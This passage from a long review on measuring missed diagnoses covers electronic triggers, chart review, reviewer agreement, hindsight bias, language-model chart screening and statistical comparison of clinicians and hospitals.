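A measure that counts only later harm therefore rewards over-testing. A hospital could bring its rate of missed strokes close to zero by scanning and admitting every dizzy patient, and the rate would not show how many of those scans and admissions were unnecessary. Kerber and colleagues calculate that a test that wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients would produce about 250 false alarms for each disabling or fatal stroke it caught. A hospital that uses the measure should at least also track its scans and admissions. Newman-Toker also recommends asking patients, some time after the visit, whether the diagnosis turned out to be right, which could catch errors in diseases that nobody is tracking.

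### Trends and totals

An undercount can still show whether diagnosis is improving. Liberman and Newman-Toker argue that a health system with no data on crossover will measure a rate that is too low, but that changes in this rate should still reflect real changes. For common problems, they think a system could update its figures every 3 or 6 months, using the latest 6 to 12 months of data.

This works only if the undercount stays about the same. The number of later strokes on record is roughly

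*H* = *M* × *p* × *c*

where *M* is the number of missed diagnoses, *p* is the share that lead to a major stroke and *c* is the share of those strokes that the records capture. A fall in *H* means better diagnosis only if *p* and *c* have not fallen. If a rival hospital opens nearby and more patients return there, *c* falls. Better control of blood pressure across the population could lower *p*, and the risk after a minor stroke does seem to have been falling for years. Heart attacks after dizziness visits offer a partial check, because if patients are going elsewhere, recorded heart attacks should fall too.

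Totals are much less reliable, because any error in *p* or *c* carries through to the total. The 2022 review estimated that misdiagnosis in US emergency departments leads to about 250,000 deaths a year. It multiplied 130 million visits by a death rate of 0.2%, which came from the single death in Ottawa. The confidence interval for that rate is 0.005% to 1.1%, which corresponds to between 6,500 and 1.4 million deaths a year.

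Newman-Toker and colleagues call that interval implausibly wide and use other evidence to narrow it to between 0.1% and 0.4%. Part of this evidence is that 0.12% of Medicare patients over 65 died within a week of going home from an emergency department with a diagnosis that was not life-threatening. But that figure counts all deaths, including those that a missed diagnosis did not cause.

Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* reports that a critic named Panthagani challenged the 0.2% rate in the *Wall Street Journal*. The review team replied that this rate would attribute 6.7% of deaths after emergency visits to misdiagnosis, close to what autopsy studies find, but she stood by her criticism. The autopsy comparison makes the estimate more believable, but the narrower range still runs from 130,000 to 520,000 deaths a year, too wide to tell whether a national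 programme had halved the number.

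## Using electronic triggers and chart review to find individual cases

Someone has to read individual charts to learn which patients went home with the wrong diagnosis, and why. Hospitals have too many charts to read them all, so they can use electronic triggers to pick out patients who, soon after going home, had an event that a missed diagnosis could explain.

Triggers designed to find every kind of injury from medical care are poor at finding diagnostic errors. *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients* (Dalal, Plombon and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 11 hospitals that used one such tool. The study found nearly 1,000 injuries, but reviewers attributed only 10 to diagnostic errors. Researchers have therefore written triggers specifically for diagnostic errors.

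### Building a trigger

The designer of a trigger first chooses which later event to look for. Common choices are an unplanned return to hospital, an admission soon after a clinic visit, a transfer from an ordinary ward to intensive care, and death. Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2012), in *Electronic health record-based surveillance of diagnostic errors in primary care*, wrote two rules and ran them on 212,165 primary care visits at two US health systems. Both rules looked at the 14 days after a visit. One flagged visits followed by an unplanned hospital admission, and the other flagged visits followed by an unscheduled trip to a clinic, urgent care centre or emergency department. The researchers had tried windows of three and four weeks in pilot reviews, but the later returns had less to do with the first visit.

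The next step is to remove events that have explanations other than a missed diagnosis. Singh and colleagues excluded planned admissions and admissions in the first 24 hours, when the clinic may have sent the patient to hospital. The rule still flagged some unusable charts, in which the clinician had written no notes, or the patient had left without seeing anyone or had refused advice to go into hospital. Reviewers discarded 15.6% of the charts flagged for an admission, down from 34.1% with an earlier version of the rule.

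Designers usually improve a rule by trial and error. *Development and validation of trigger tools in primary care* describes a team looking for patients with very poorly controlled diabetes who had not had a follow-up blood test. The team ran its rule, read 20 charts, adjusted the definitions to remove false alarms, and repeated this until reading more charts led to no further changes. It then tested the final rule on a mixture of flagged and unflagged charts, without telling the reviewers which were which.

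Singh and colleagues also mixed in unflagged charts as a control group. At least two doctors from outside institutions read each usable chart.

| What followed the primary care visit | Charts sampled | Errors confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned admission within 14 days | 674 | 141 | 20.9% |
| Unscheduled visit within 14 days | 669 | 36 | 5.4% |
| Neither | 614 | 13 | 2.1% |

The last column shows the positive predictive value for the two triggers and the background rate for the controls. A reviewer would have to read about five charts flagged by the admission trigger to find one error, compared with 47 unflagged charts. The researchers estimate that the admission trigger's predictive value would rise to 24.8% if a computer could recognise all the unusable charts, which would still leave about three in four flagged admissions explained by something other than an error.

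### Reviewing the flagged charts

Most recent studies use a form called the Revised Safer Dx Instrument. A reviewer reads the chart and rates 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first 12 cover matters such as the history, the physical findings and whether the doctor considered other diagnoses. The last is an overall judgement of whether there was a missed opportunity. As Khan and colleagues explain, the first 12 ratings prepare the reviewer for that judgement and are not added up into a score.

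Researchers use different cut-offs for that last item. Mahajan, White and colleagues (2025) counted a rating of 5 or more as an error and sent charts rated 4 to a second reviewer (*Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*). Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) also treated a 3 as unsure (*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*).

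The form makes reviews more uniform, but they still depend on a doctor's opinion. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* tested the original version on 389 primary care patients, 129 of whom had a diagnostic error according to earlier reviewers. A doctor who didn't know those verdicts filled in the form for every patient. This kind of test can show whether the form reproduces other reviewers' opinions, but it can't show whether they were right.

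Mahajan and colleagues used the form at five US children's emergency departments. They ran three triggers on visits from 2019: a return within 10 days that led to admission, a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of admission, and death within 24 hours. The return trigger flagged 7,615 records, so they drew about 400 at random from each site. Adding the records from the other two triggers brought the total to 2,937.

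A single reviewer quickly screened all 2,937 records and set aside the 95% that were very unlikely to contain an error, such as cases where a cold had turned into bronchiolitis, a chest infection of small children. Detailed review of the remaining 151 found 76 missed opportunities, most often involving brain disorders such as bleeding or infection, lung infections, and appendicitis. Half of the charts reviewed in detail therefore contained an error, the figure highlighted in the paper's abstract. The triggers' positive predictive value was much lower, at 2.6% (76 of 2,937). It was 3.0% for returns, 1.9% for transfers to intensive care and zero for the 112 deaths.

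The researchers had expected about 182 errors, based on earlier work. They may have found fewer because these hospitals diagnose children unusually well, or because the quick screen discarded some errors. The share of records with an error ranged from 0.6% to 4.4% across sites, and differences in how strict the reviewers were could explain that range as easily as differences in how well the doctors diagnosed.

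### Why most returns are not errors

Many emergency departments routinely review patients who return within 72 hours for any reason. About 7% of patients return within three days and 22% within 30 days, according to figures cited in *Predicting Elevated Risk of Hospitalization Following Emergency Department Discharges* (Hong, Polgreen and Segre, 2024). Some patients who return have an illness that got worse despite the right treatment. Others are anxious, did not understand their instructions, or came back because a doctor had asked them to.

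*Unscheduled return visits to a Dutch inner-city emergency department* sorted 2,492 returns by cause. Nearly half (49%) were due to the illness, and in most of these the patient had more tests but kept the same diagnosis. Another 41% were due to the patient, usually because they were worried about their health. Only 10% were due to the doctor, including 61 patients who had gone home without a prescription for painkillers. A wrong or delayed diagnosis explained 111 returns, or 4.5% of the total.

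The share of return visits linked to error varies a good deal between hospitals. In *Revisits within 48 Hours to a Thai Emergency Department*, misdiagnosis accounted for 40 of 172 returns (23%). But only 0.19% of that hospital's patients came back within 48 hours, so patients who were worried or mildly ill may mostly have stayed at home or gone elsewhere. *Physician-related factors associated with unscheduled revisits to the emergency department* cites a range of 5% to 45% for the share of 72-hour returns related to medical error.

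Differences in definitions also widen the range of reported results. *ED Revisits Within 72 Hours to a Tertiary Health Care Facility*, a study from Dubai, counts a return as illness-related only if the patient received the proper investigation and treatment the first time. A reviewer therefore has to decide whether the first doctor made a mistake before classifying the return.

Without chart review, admissions caused by serious illness can be counted as diagnostic errors. Hong and colleagues trained a model on 5.5 million Californian emergency visits and, without reviewing charts, labelled a visit a diagnostic error if almost any hospital admission followed within a set number of days. The model predicted these admissions fairly well, but its strongest predictors included frequent earlier hospital stays and diagnoses such as cancer, sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis. People with these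 conditions often need hospital care however good their doctors are, so the model had learned to detect serious illness. Its predictions could help a hospital decide whom to phone after discharge, but they don't identify misdiagnosed patients.

### Adding a symptom and a disease

A trigger produces fewer false alarms if the later event fits a particular mistake at the first visit. *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors* (Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes two triggers written for the US Veterans Affairs health system. The first selected patients with risk factors for stroke who came to an emergency department with dizziness, went home, and were hospitalized with a stroke or TIA within 30 days. Reviewers found a missed opportunity in diagnosis in 39 of 82 charts (48%). The second selected patients who went home with abdominal pain and an abnormal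 temperature and were hospitalized for any reason within 10 days. Reviewers found a missed opportunity in 31 of 104 charts (30%).

For comparison, Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers*, reviewed the charts of patients at nine Boston-area hospitals who returned within 72 hours and were admitted for any reason. They confirmed 21 errors in 191 charts, or 11%. The gap is in the expected direction, because an admission for stroke after a visit for dizziness is more suspicious than an admission for any reason after any visit. The hospitals and reviewers also differed, so the rules may not account for the whole gap.

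The dizziness rule's 48% is also close to the result of Kerber and colleagues' Kaiser Permanente study, in which timing linked about half of later strokes to the dizziness visit. The two figures don't have to match, because reviewers count only missed opportunities.

Specific rules find only the mistakes their designers thought of. A hospital that used only the dizziness rule would not find its missed cases of appendicitis. Enayati, Sir and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Diagnostic Safety Risks in Emergency Departments*, planned to start with general triggers and keep pairs such as dizziness and stroke in reserve. Their reserve list also included a patient's move from a medical to a surgical team within 48 hours, which can mean the first team had the wrong diagnosis.

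A middle course is to accept any symptom but limit the later diagnosis to conditions for which emergency care matters most. *Scalable screening for emergency department missed opportunities for diagnosis using sequential eTriggers*, from 2025, did this for patients admitted within nine days of an emergency visit. A language model then labelled 110 of the 207 flagged cases as errors. From a blinded review of 40 cases, the researchers estimated that 45% of the cases the model labelled as errors were real errors and that it had missed none. That implies about 50 real errors among the 207, or 24%. On this rough estimate, limiting the conditions doubled the share of flagged cases that were real errors compared with an ordinary return trigger, and adding the language model nearly doubled it again.

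### Machine learning on reviewed charts

Zimolzak and colleagues also tried to automate the reviewers' work. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on the reviewers' verdicts and up to 153 facts about each patient, such as laboratory results, vital signs and visit times.

| Trigger | Charts | Confirmed by reviewers | Flagged by the model | Correct flags | Errors the model missed |
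|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness, then stroke or TIA | 82 | 39 (48%) | 39 | 36 (92%) | 3 |
| Abdominal pain with abnormal temperature, then admission | 104 | 31 (30%) | 28 | 26 (93%) | 5 |

These percentages are probably too high. The researchers divided the charts into a training set and a test set, but they had so few charts that they published the results for both sets together. A model can come close to memorising its training charts. Suppose, hypothetically, that 27 of the 39 dizziness flags were on training charts and all 27 were correct. The three mistakes would then be among the 12 flags on new charts, and the positive predictive value for new charts, which is the one that matters in practice, would be 75%.

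Another problem is that the dizziness model started with 148 variables for only 82 patients. The researchers kept those that seemed related to the verdict at a significance level of 10%. Even if none of the variables were really related to errors, about 15 would pass that test by chance. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and say the method needs testing on an independent population.

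*Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* reports a weaker result from the same health system. Its model was trained on millions of emergency visits, without reviewers' verdicts. It predicted each patient's diagnosis and risk of death, and gave a high score when the doctor's recorded diagnosis differed from the prediction and the patient's risk had risen. Three specialists then reviewed 130 visits for missed pneumonia. The correlation between the score and their ratings was 0.25 for the risk of preventable harm and 0.36 for a change of diagnosis, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Such a score could help reviewers decide which charts to read first, but could not replace chart review.

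### Estimating the total from unflagged charts

A trigger can have a high positive predictive value and still miss most errors. At one of the two health systems that Singh and colleagues studied, the admission trigger flagged 220 patients in a year with 106,022 visits. At a positive predictive value of 20.9%, about 46 of those patients would have had an error. If only half of the year's visits met neither rule, the control rate of 2.1% would imply about 1,100 more errors among them.

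To estimate the total, reviewers have to read some unflagged charts too. They can read a larger share of the high-risk groups and then correct for it by weighting. If a group contains *N* patients and reviewers read *n* of them at random, each chart they read stands for *N*/*n* patients. The estimated total is

*T* = Σ (*N*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ) × *x*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is the number of errors they find in group *j*.

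Dalal and colleagues did this for 9,147 general medical stays at a Boston hospital and reviewed 675 of them. The group sizes below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Group | Stays | Reviewed | Harmful errors found | Weight | Estimated harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care after 24 hours | 130 | 130 | 37 | 1 | 37 |
| Death within 90 days of admission | 366 | 141 | 18 | 2.6 | 47 |
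| Other warning signs, such as worsening kidney function | 4,250 | 298 | 23 | 14.3 | 329 |
| None of these | 4,400 | 106 | 6 | 41.5 | 249 |

The estimates add up to about 660, or 7.2% of all stays. The unweighted rate was higher, at 84 out of 675, or 12.4%, because the sample deliberately included so many very ill patients. Transfers and deaths had the highest error rates, but a hospital that reviewed only those would find about one in eight of the harmful errors.

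The estimate is weakest in the last group, where the weights make six errors account for more than a third of the total. One more error in that group would have raised the overall rate from 7.2% to 7.7%. This is largely why the confidence interval is wide, at 4.7% to 9.8%. Reviewing few of the patients without warning signs makes the estimate less precise but not too low on average, because the weights correct for the small sample. Newman-Toker, in his editorial on the study, suggests instead that the researchers probably reviewed too few of these patients and may therefore have underestimated the harm.

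In the groups with warning signs, 43 of the 78 errors caused major or fatal harm, compared with none of the six in the last group. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent deaths and disabilities has good reason to start with the high-risk groups.

The same weights can be applied to all errors, harmful or not. BMJ Group's *Most preventable, underscoring need for new approaches to surveillance, say researchers* gives the number of errors found in each group (54, 34, 52 and 20), which, when weighted, implies an error in about 19% of stays. Marx and colleagues avoided weighting by reviewing inpatients at five Swiss hospitals in random order until they had enough errors to analyse. They found at least one error in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%. This method is simpler, but such a sample will include few very ill patients.

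Enayati and colleagues planned a different comparison, matching each flagged patient with an unflagged patient of similar age who had come in for the same reason. This is a good way to test whether errors are more common among flagged patients. It can't be used to estimate the total number of errors without further information, because the matched patients resemble the flagged ones rather than unflagged patients in general.

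### How often reviewers agree

All these figures depend on reviewers' judgements, and reviewers often disagree. Simple percentages hide this, because most charts contain no error and two reviewers will agree on many of them whatever they do. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of charts on which the reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

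The two Swiss reviewers agreed on 86% of charts. If each had labelled one chart in seven an error at random, they would have agreed on about 76%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or a little over 0.4. The published value is 0.43. For the same verdicts, Marx and colleagues also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.84, which most readers would call excellent. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected when one answer is much more common than the other.

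The Swiss reviewers independently agreed on 18 errors and gave different verdicts on 48 charts. After discussion, they and senior colleagues decided that 32 of the 48 charts also showed errors. The reviewers had therefore initially disagreed on nearly two-thirds of the errors in the study.

Singh and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.37 for agreement between reviewers. They sent 285 disputed charts to a third doctor, who found an error in 30% of them, so nearly half of all the errors counted in the study depended on that doctor's judgment. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, the English study of randomly chosen consultations, reported a higher kappa of 0.63.

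In the Boston study, kappa was 0.52 between individual reviewers and 0.87 after panel discussion. The second figure measures agreement between the verdict two reviewers reached together and the verdict of an expert panel that could see their forms, so it doesn't show that individual reviewers came to agree with each other. Such a panel is likely to agree with the earlier verdict more often than one that hasn't seen it. Dalal and colleagues conclude that discussing a case is the most important step. Discussion probably does correct oversights, but a second panel working separately might have settled the doubtful cases differently.

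### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. Suppose the chart of the woman with the later stroke mentioned that she was "unsteady on standing". A reader who didn't know about the stroke might attribute this to an hour of vomiting. A reader who knew about it would probably see a sign of a problem in the cerebellum and wonder how the doctor could have ignored it.

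To limit hindsight bias, Singh and colleagues told reviewers to judge the doctor only on information that was available, or easy to get, at the first visit. They did not ask about harm, since knowing that a patient was badly hurt can make a decision look worse. They also did not tell reviewers which charts the triggers had flagged. But the reviewers read the following months of each chart to find out what the patient really had, so they would have seen any admission. Hindsight may therefore explain part of the difference between the 20.9% error rate after admissions and the 2.1% rate in the control group, where usually nothing dramatic had happened.

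Marx and colleagues had reviewers read each chart in chronological order, starting with what the doctors knew at admission. In a stricter version, reviewers would write down what they would have done and only then read the rest of the chart. But reviewers need some later information, because without it they can say that an examination was incomplete but not that the diagnosis was wrong. Dalal and colleagues looked at later visits and deaths in about a third of their cases, mainly when the diagnosis was uncertain or reviewers disagreed.

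Newman-Toker would avoid the problem by calling harm preventable if a change in practice later reduces it, but this definition works for rates of harm and not for a single patient.

### Screening charts with language models

The doctors in the study by Marks and colleagues took a median of 5 minutes to read each chart, or about 45 minutes for each error they found among the 72-hour returns. Because this was slow, the researchers tested whether a language model could do the first reading. They gave six commercial models, drawn from Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT, the records of 288 flagged patients and instructions based on Safer Dx. They then compared the models' answers with the verdicts that at least two doctors had reached.

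| Model | Errors found among 72-hour returns (of 21) | False alarms (of 170) | Errors found among transfers to intensive care (of 18) | False alarms (of 79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 75 | 10 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 72 | 4 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 35 | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 52 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 57 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9 | 29 | 1 | 2 |

No model was reliable enough to replace the doctors. Claude Sonnet 4 found most of the errors among the returns, but four out of five cases it flagged had no error. It may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to develop the instructions they gave every model. They last ran the models in March 2026, so the results don't cover models released since.

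Each model also estimated the probability that a chart contained an error, so the models can be compared regardless of how readily they flagged errors. The *area under the curve* is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen chart with an error than to a randomly chosen chart without one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Among the returns, all six models scored between 0.65 and 0.73, so they ranked the charts about equally well and differed mainly in how readily they flagged errors. Among the transfers to intensive care, GPT-5 scored 0.82 and the others between 0.57 and 0.69.

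GPT-5 mini agreed most with the doctors but found the fewest errors. Its average AC1 with individual doctors was 0.75, almost as high as the 0.78 between doctors, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.31. GPT-5 mini agreed so often because errors were rare and it rarely reported one. A program that always answered "no error" would match the final verdict on 249 of the 288 charts (86%) without finding any errors. Knowing that a model agrees with doctors as well as they agree with each other is therefore of little use without also knowing how many errors the model found.

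Marks and colleagues estimate that a model could cut the reading time for these charts from 24 hours to about 12 while still finding at least 80% of the errors. They chose the best model and cut-off for each group using the same charts they used to measure the time saved, so a hospital should expect to save less time on new charts. They recommend testing models locally before using them to decide which charts a doctor reads.

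Language models do much better when the mistake is visible in the document. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Qwen3 correctly classified 320 of 335 known errors in radiology reports, while three radiologists correctly classified 223, 178 and 152. Every report in that comparison contained an error, so the comparison couldn't measure false alarms. To spot a missed stroke in an emergency chart, by contrast, a model has to judge what a doctor should have suspected, often from notes that leave out the most important finding.

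*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) uses a stricter test, built from pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence, which is correct in one note and wrong in the other. A model passes only if it flags the note with the error and clears the other. The paper reports that models could locate the relevant evidence but could not judge it properly. Standard scores hid this, because a model that tends to give both notes the same answer still gets half of them right.

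When a hospital uses a model to screen charts, doctors need to read a random sample of the charts it clears to estimate how many errors it misses. If the model clears 1,000 charts and doctors find two errors in a sample of 100, the estimate is 20 missed errors among the 1,000. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two cases.

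## Comparing clinicians and hospitals by the misses found later

Once hospitals can count missed strokes, people will want to compare doctors by their counts, and regulators will want to compare hospitals, but the counts alone don't show who is better at diagnosis. A doctor may have few misses found later because she is good at diagnosis, because her patients are healthier, or because she scans so many of them that she rarely misses a stroke.

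These explanations are hard to tell apart because hospitals mostly learn the truth about patients whom a doctor chose to test. This problem is called *selective testing*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) traces it to research from the 1970s and 1980s on judging a diagnostic test when only some patients, often those who already look ill, get the definitive check. Two invented emergency doctors illustrate the difficulty.

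| | Dr Adams | Dr Brook | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dizzy patients seen | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Patients who were having a stroke | 40 | 20 | No |
| MRI scans ordered | 100 | 300 | Yes |
| Strokes found by the scans | 24 | 12 | Yes |
| Strokes sent home undiagnosed | 16 | 8 | No |
| Later admissions for a major stroke | 4 | 2 | Yes |

Dr Adams and Dr Brook both recognised 60% of the strokes they saw, and Dr Adams needed only a third as many scans. Counting later admissions would still rate her twice as bad as Dr Brook, because more of her patients were having strokes. Dividing each doctor's later admissions by all their recorded strokes would make the doctors equal (4 of 28 and 2 of 14), but only because the example assumes that a quarter of each doctor's missed strokes lead to a later admission. It would also ignore Dr Brook's 200 extra scans.

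Random assignment removes the difference in patients. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2024), a review of research on doctors' decisions, describes a study in which each hospital patient was randomly assigned to one of two teams of trainee doctors. One team came from a higher-ranked medical school. Patients of both teams did about equally well, so a comparison based only on later harm would have shown little difference between the teams. But the team from the lower-ranked school used more tests, and its patients had longer and more expensive stays.

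### Radiologists who see similar patients

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) compares radiologists in the US Veterans Affairs health system, where patients are assigned to radiologists in a way that is close to random. Each chest X-ray goes to whichever radiologist is available, so radiologists at the same hospital see similar patients over time. The researchers counted a miss when a radiologist did not diagnose pneumonia but the patient received a pneumonia diagnosis soon afterwards.

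False alarms leave no such trace, but random assignment makes it possible to work them out. If every radiologist's patients include the same share with pneumonia, *S*, then the share who are false alarms is

*F* = *D* − (*S* − *M*)

where *D* is the share the radiologist diagnoses and *M* is the share the radiologist misses. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A radiologist who diagnoses 153 and misses 7 must have been right about 93 and wrong about 60. Nobody observes *S* directly, so the researchers had to estimate it, and without further assumptions the data give only a range for each radiologist's skill.

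Miss rates can still reveal differences in skill when compared with diagnosis rates. If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in how readily they diagnosed pneumonia, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases, or at worst the same number, because each extra diagnosis would either catch a case or be a false alarm. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it. Among similar patients, differences in caution alone can't explain that pattern.

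Currie and colleagues set out a simplified version of the model. Each X-ray gives the radiologist an impression of how much it looks like pneumonia, which averages 1 in patients who have the disease and 0 in those who don't. The impression is noisy, with a standard deviation of 1/*g*, so a higher *g* means more skill. The radiologist diagnoses pneumonia whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold, *k*. The model's main relations are

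true positive rate = Φ(*g*(1 − *k*))

false positive rate = Φ(−*gk*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The true positive rate is the share of pneumonia cases the radiologist catches, and the false positive rate is the share of other patients given the diagnosis wrongly. With 100 pneumonia cases per 1,000 patients, three imaginary radiologists would get these results:

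| Skill (*g*) | Threshold (*k*) | Pneumonia diagnoses | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 118 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 153 | 60 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 264 | 166 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 without changing skill adds 111 diagnoses and prevents five misses. Reducing skill from 4 to 3 at the same threshold adds both diagnoses and misses, which is the pattern in the real data.

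The calculation also works in reverse. If *z*(*p*) is the point on the bell curve with a share *p* below it, then

*g* = *z*(true positive rate) − *z*(false positive rate)

For the second radiologist, this is 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3. Two observed rates are therefore enough to separate skill from caution.

In the full model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from about 9% to about 12%. The estimates also suggest that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and that the less skilled ones sensibly compensate by diagnosing more readily. In the simplified model, the best threshold is

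*k* = 1/2 + *b*/*g*²

where *b* is negative if misses are costly enough, given how common the disease is. With *b* at −1.8, the best threshold is 0.39 for a radiologist with a skill of 4 and 0.30 for one with a skill of 3. A hospital that ordered everyone to use the same threshold would take away this protection without making anyone better at reading X-rays. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu conclude that improving skill would work better than uniform guidelines.

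The study depends on X-rays being assigned to radiologists at random. If a hospital sends its hardest cases to its best radiologists, those radiologists will look worse than they are. The later diagnosis is also imperfect evidence, because some patients develop pneumonia after the X-ray and some cases clear up without a second visit. These errors do little harm to the comparison if they affect every radiologist's patients equally, but they may not. A confident report of clear lungs could discourage the next doctor from looking for pneumonia again, which would hide some of the confident radiologists' misses. The model also gives each radiologist a single level of skill, although a radiologist could be good at reading young patients' X-rays and poor at reading those of patients with scarred lungs.

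Researchers can sometimes compare doctors without randomly assigning patients to them. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) relies on doctors often having to choose a treatment before a test result arrives. A doctor might prescribe an antibiotic on Monday and learn on Thursday whether the sample contained bacteria. The result shows whether the decision was right, for treated and untreated patients alike. This method still covers only patients who had the test, and patients may choose their doctor.

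### Heart attacks in patients nobody tested

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied how doctors decide whether to test emergency patients for a blocked heart artery. Patients with chest pain or breathlessness may need a stress test or a catheter examination to look for a blockage. They trained a machine-learning model to predict from medical records which patients would turn out to need treatment for one, and compared its predictions with the doctors' testing decisions.

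Doctors tested many patients whose predicted risk was low, and those tests seldom led to useful treatment. They also left some high-risk patients untested, and many of those patients went on to have serious heart problems or die. If doctors had been right to skip those tests because of information the model lacked, such as how a patient looked or described the pain, the untested patients should have done well. Currie and colleagues summarise the explanation as doctors giving too much weight to a few obvious features and too little to subtler ones.

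A later heart attack does not prove that a test would have prevented it, so the researchers also compared shifts. Some emergency shifts test more patients than others, and patients don't choose when to fall ill according to who is on duty. If the shifts are otherwise alike, the effect of a test is

effect per test = difference in later events / difference in testing rate

In an invented example, low-testing shifts test 20% of high-risk patients, and 12% of all high-risk patients on those shifts later have a heart problem. High-testing shifts test 40%, and 10% later have a heart problem. Testing 20 more patients out of every 100 therefore prevents 2 heart problems, or one for every ten extra tests. In the real comparison, extra testing helped high-risk patients but not low-risk ones, which supported both earlier findings.

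This comparison assumes that the shifts differ only in testing. A doctor who orders more tests may also admit more patients, prescribe more drugs or take longer over each examination, and any of these could explain better results. The comparison also provides little information about patients who would be tested on every shift or on none.

Schubert and colleagues, who include Obermeyer, describe another danger of training such a model only on tested patients. Imagine 1,000 people with a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), of whom 20 have a heart condition that an ECG can't show. Doctors test 12 of the 20, because their pain is worrying, and 49 of the other 980. About 20% of the tested patients then have the condition, compared with under 1% of the untested ones. Doctors test nearly everyone with an alarming ECG, so the condition is about as common among the tested patients in that group as in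 the whole group. A model trained on tested patients could therefore learn that a normal ECG is a sign of this condition.

Something like this happened when the researchers trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone the catheter examination. The models predicted which of these patients needed a blocked artery reopened or bypassed with an area under the curve of 0.74 to 0.77. For serious heart problems within 30 days among untested patients, the figure was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. These are different outcomes, and not every later heart problem comes from a missed diagnosis, but a poor measure of missed diagnoses would normally pull the result towards 0.5, not below it. Models trained on types of heart attack visible on an ECG did much better, at 0.68 to 0.71. Before a hospital uses a model to accuse doctors of leaving high-risk patients untested,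 it should check that those patients actually did badly.

Not every study allows for differences in skill. Currie and colleagues describe a study of scans for blood clots in the lungs, in which Abaluck and others ranked each doctor's patients by how much they seemed to need a scan. They then inferred the doctor's threshold from the scanned patient who seemed to need it least. This part of their analysis assumes that all doctors are equally good at spotting who needs a scan, which the radiology results suggest could be badly wrong.

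### Figures that arrive late

Hospitals usually have neither random assignment nor a research team, but they can regularly count the misses found later. *Computable phenotype for diagnostic error* (2024) reports that the electronic records and insurance claims of three health systems contained the data needed for a basic SPADE measure. A dashboard can therefore show the rate of these misses over the last 6 or 12 months and be updated every quarter.

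The latest months will look better than they were. Suppose a hospital system sends home 10,000 dizzy patients in June, and 20 of them will have a stroke within 30 days. If an analyst runs the figures on 30 June, patients seen at the start of the month will have been followed for four weeks, but those seen on the 29th for only one day. Under the early-burst model described earlier, about 16 of the 20 strokes would have happened by then, so June would seem nearly a fifth better than May. If admissions also take 30 days to reach the database, June would appear to have had no strokes.

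The simplest way to avoid undercounting misses from recent visits is to leave out each visit until the observation window and the usual reporting delay have both passed. With 30 days for each, a 12-month dashboard would cover visits from about 2 to 14 months ago. An analyst who needs a quicker answer can estimate the final count by dividing the count so far by the share of events normally recorded by that point, but the newest figures will be the least reliable.

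Some measures are much slower. The Johns Hopkins dizziness measure needs three years of visits and 360 days of follow-up, so even if the data arrived instantly, the average visit would be two and a half years old when the hospital saw the result.

The length of the rolling period involves a similar compromise. If each quarterly figure covers the previous 12 months of visits, consecutive figures share nine months of data, and an improvement takes a year to show fully. With a six-month period, the improvement shows fully in six months, but each figure includes half as many strokes, so its random error is about 40% larger.

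Individual doctors still can't be compared reliably when the outcome is rare. If an emergency doctor sends home 100 dizzy patients a year, and each has a 0.2% chance of a stroke within a month, there is an 82% chance that none of that year's patients will have one. A colleague whose patients have twice the risk still has a 67% chance of a year without strokes, so one such year barely distinguishes the two doctors. A reasonably precise estimate needs 50 strokes, which would take 250 years to occur among the first doctor's patients.

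### Telling doctors what happened to their patients

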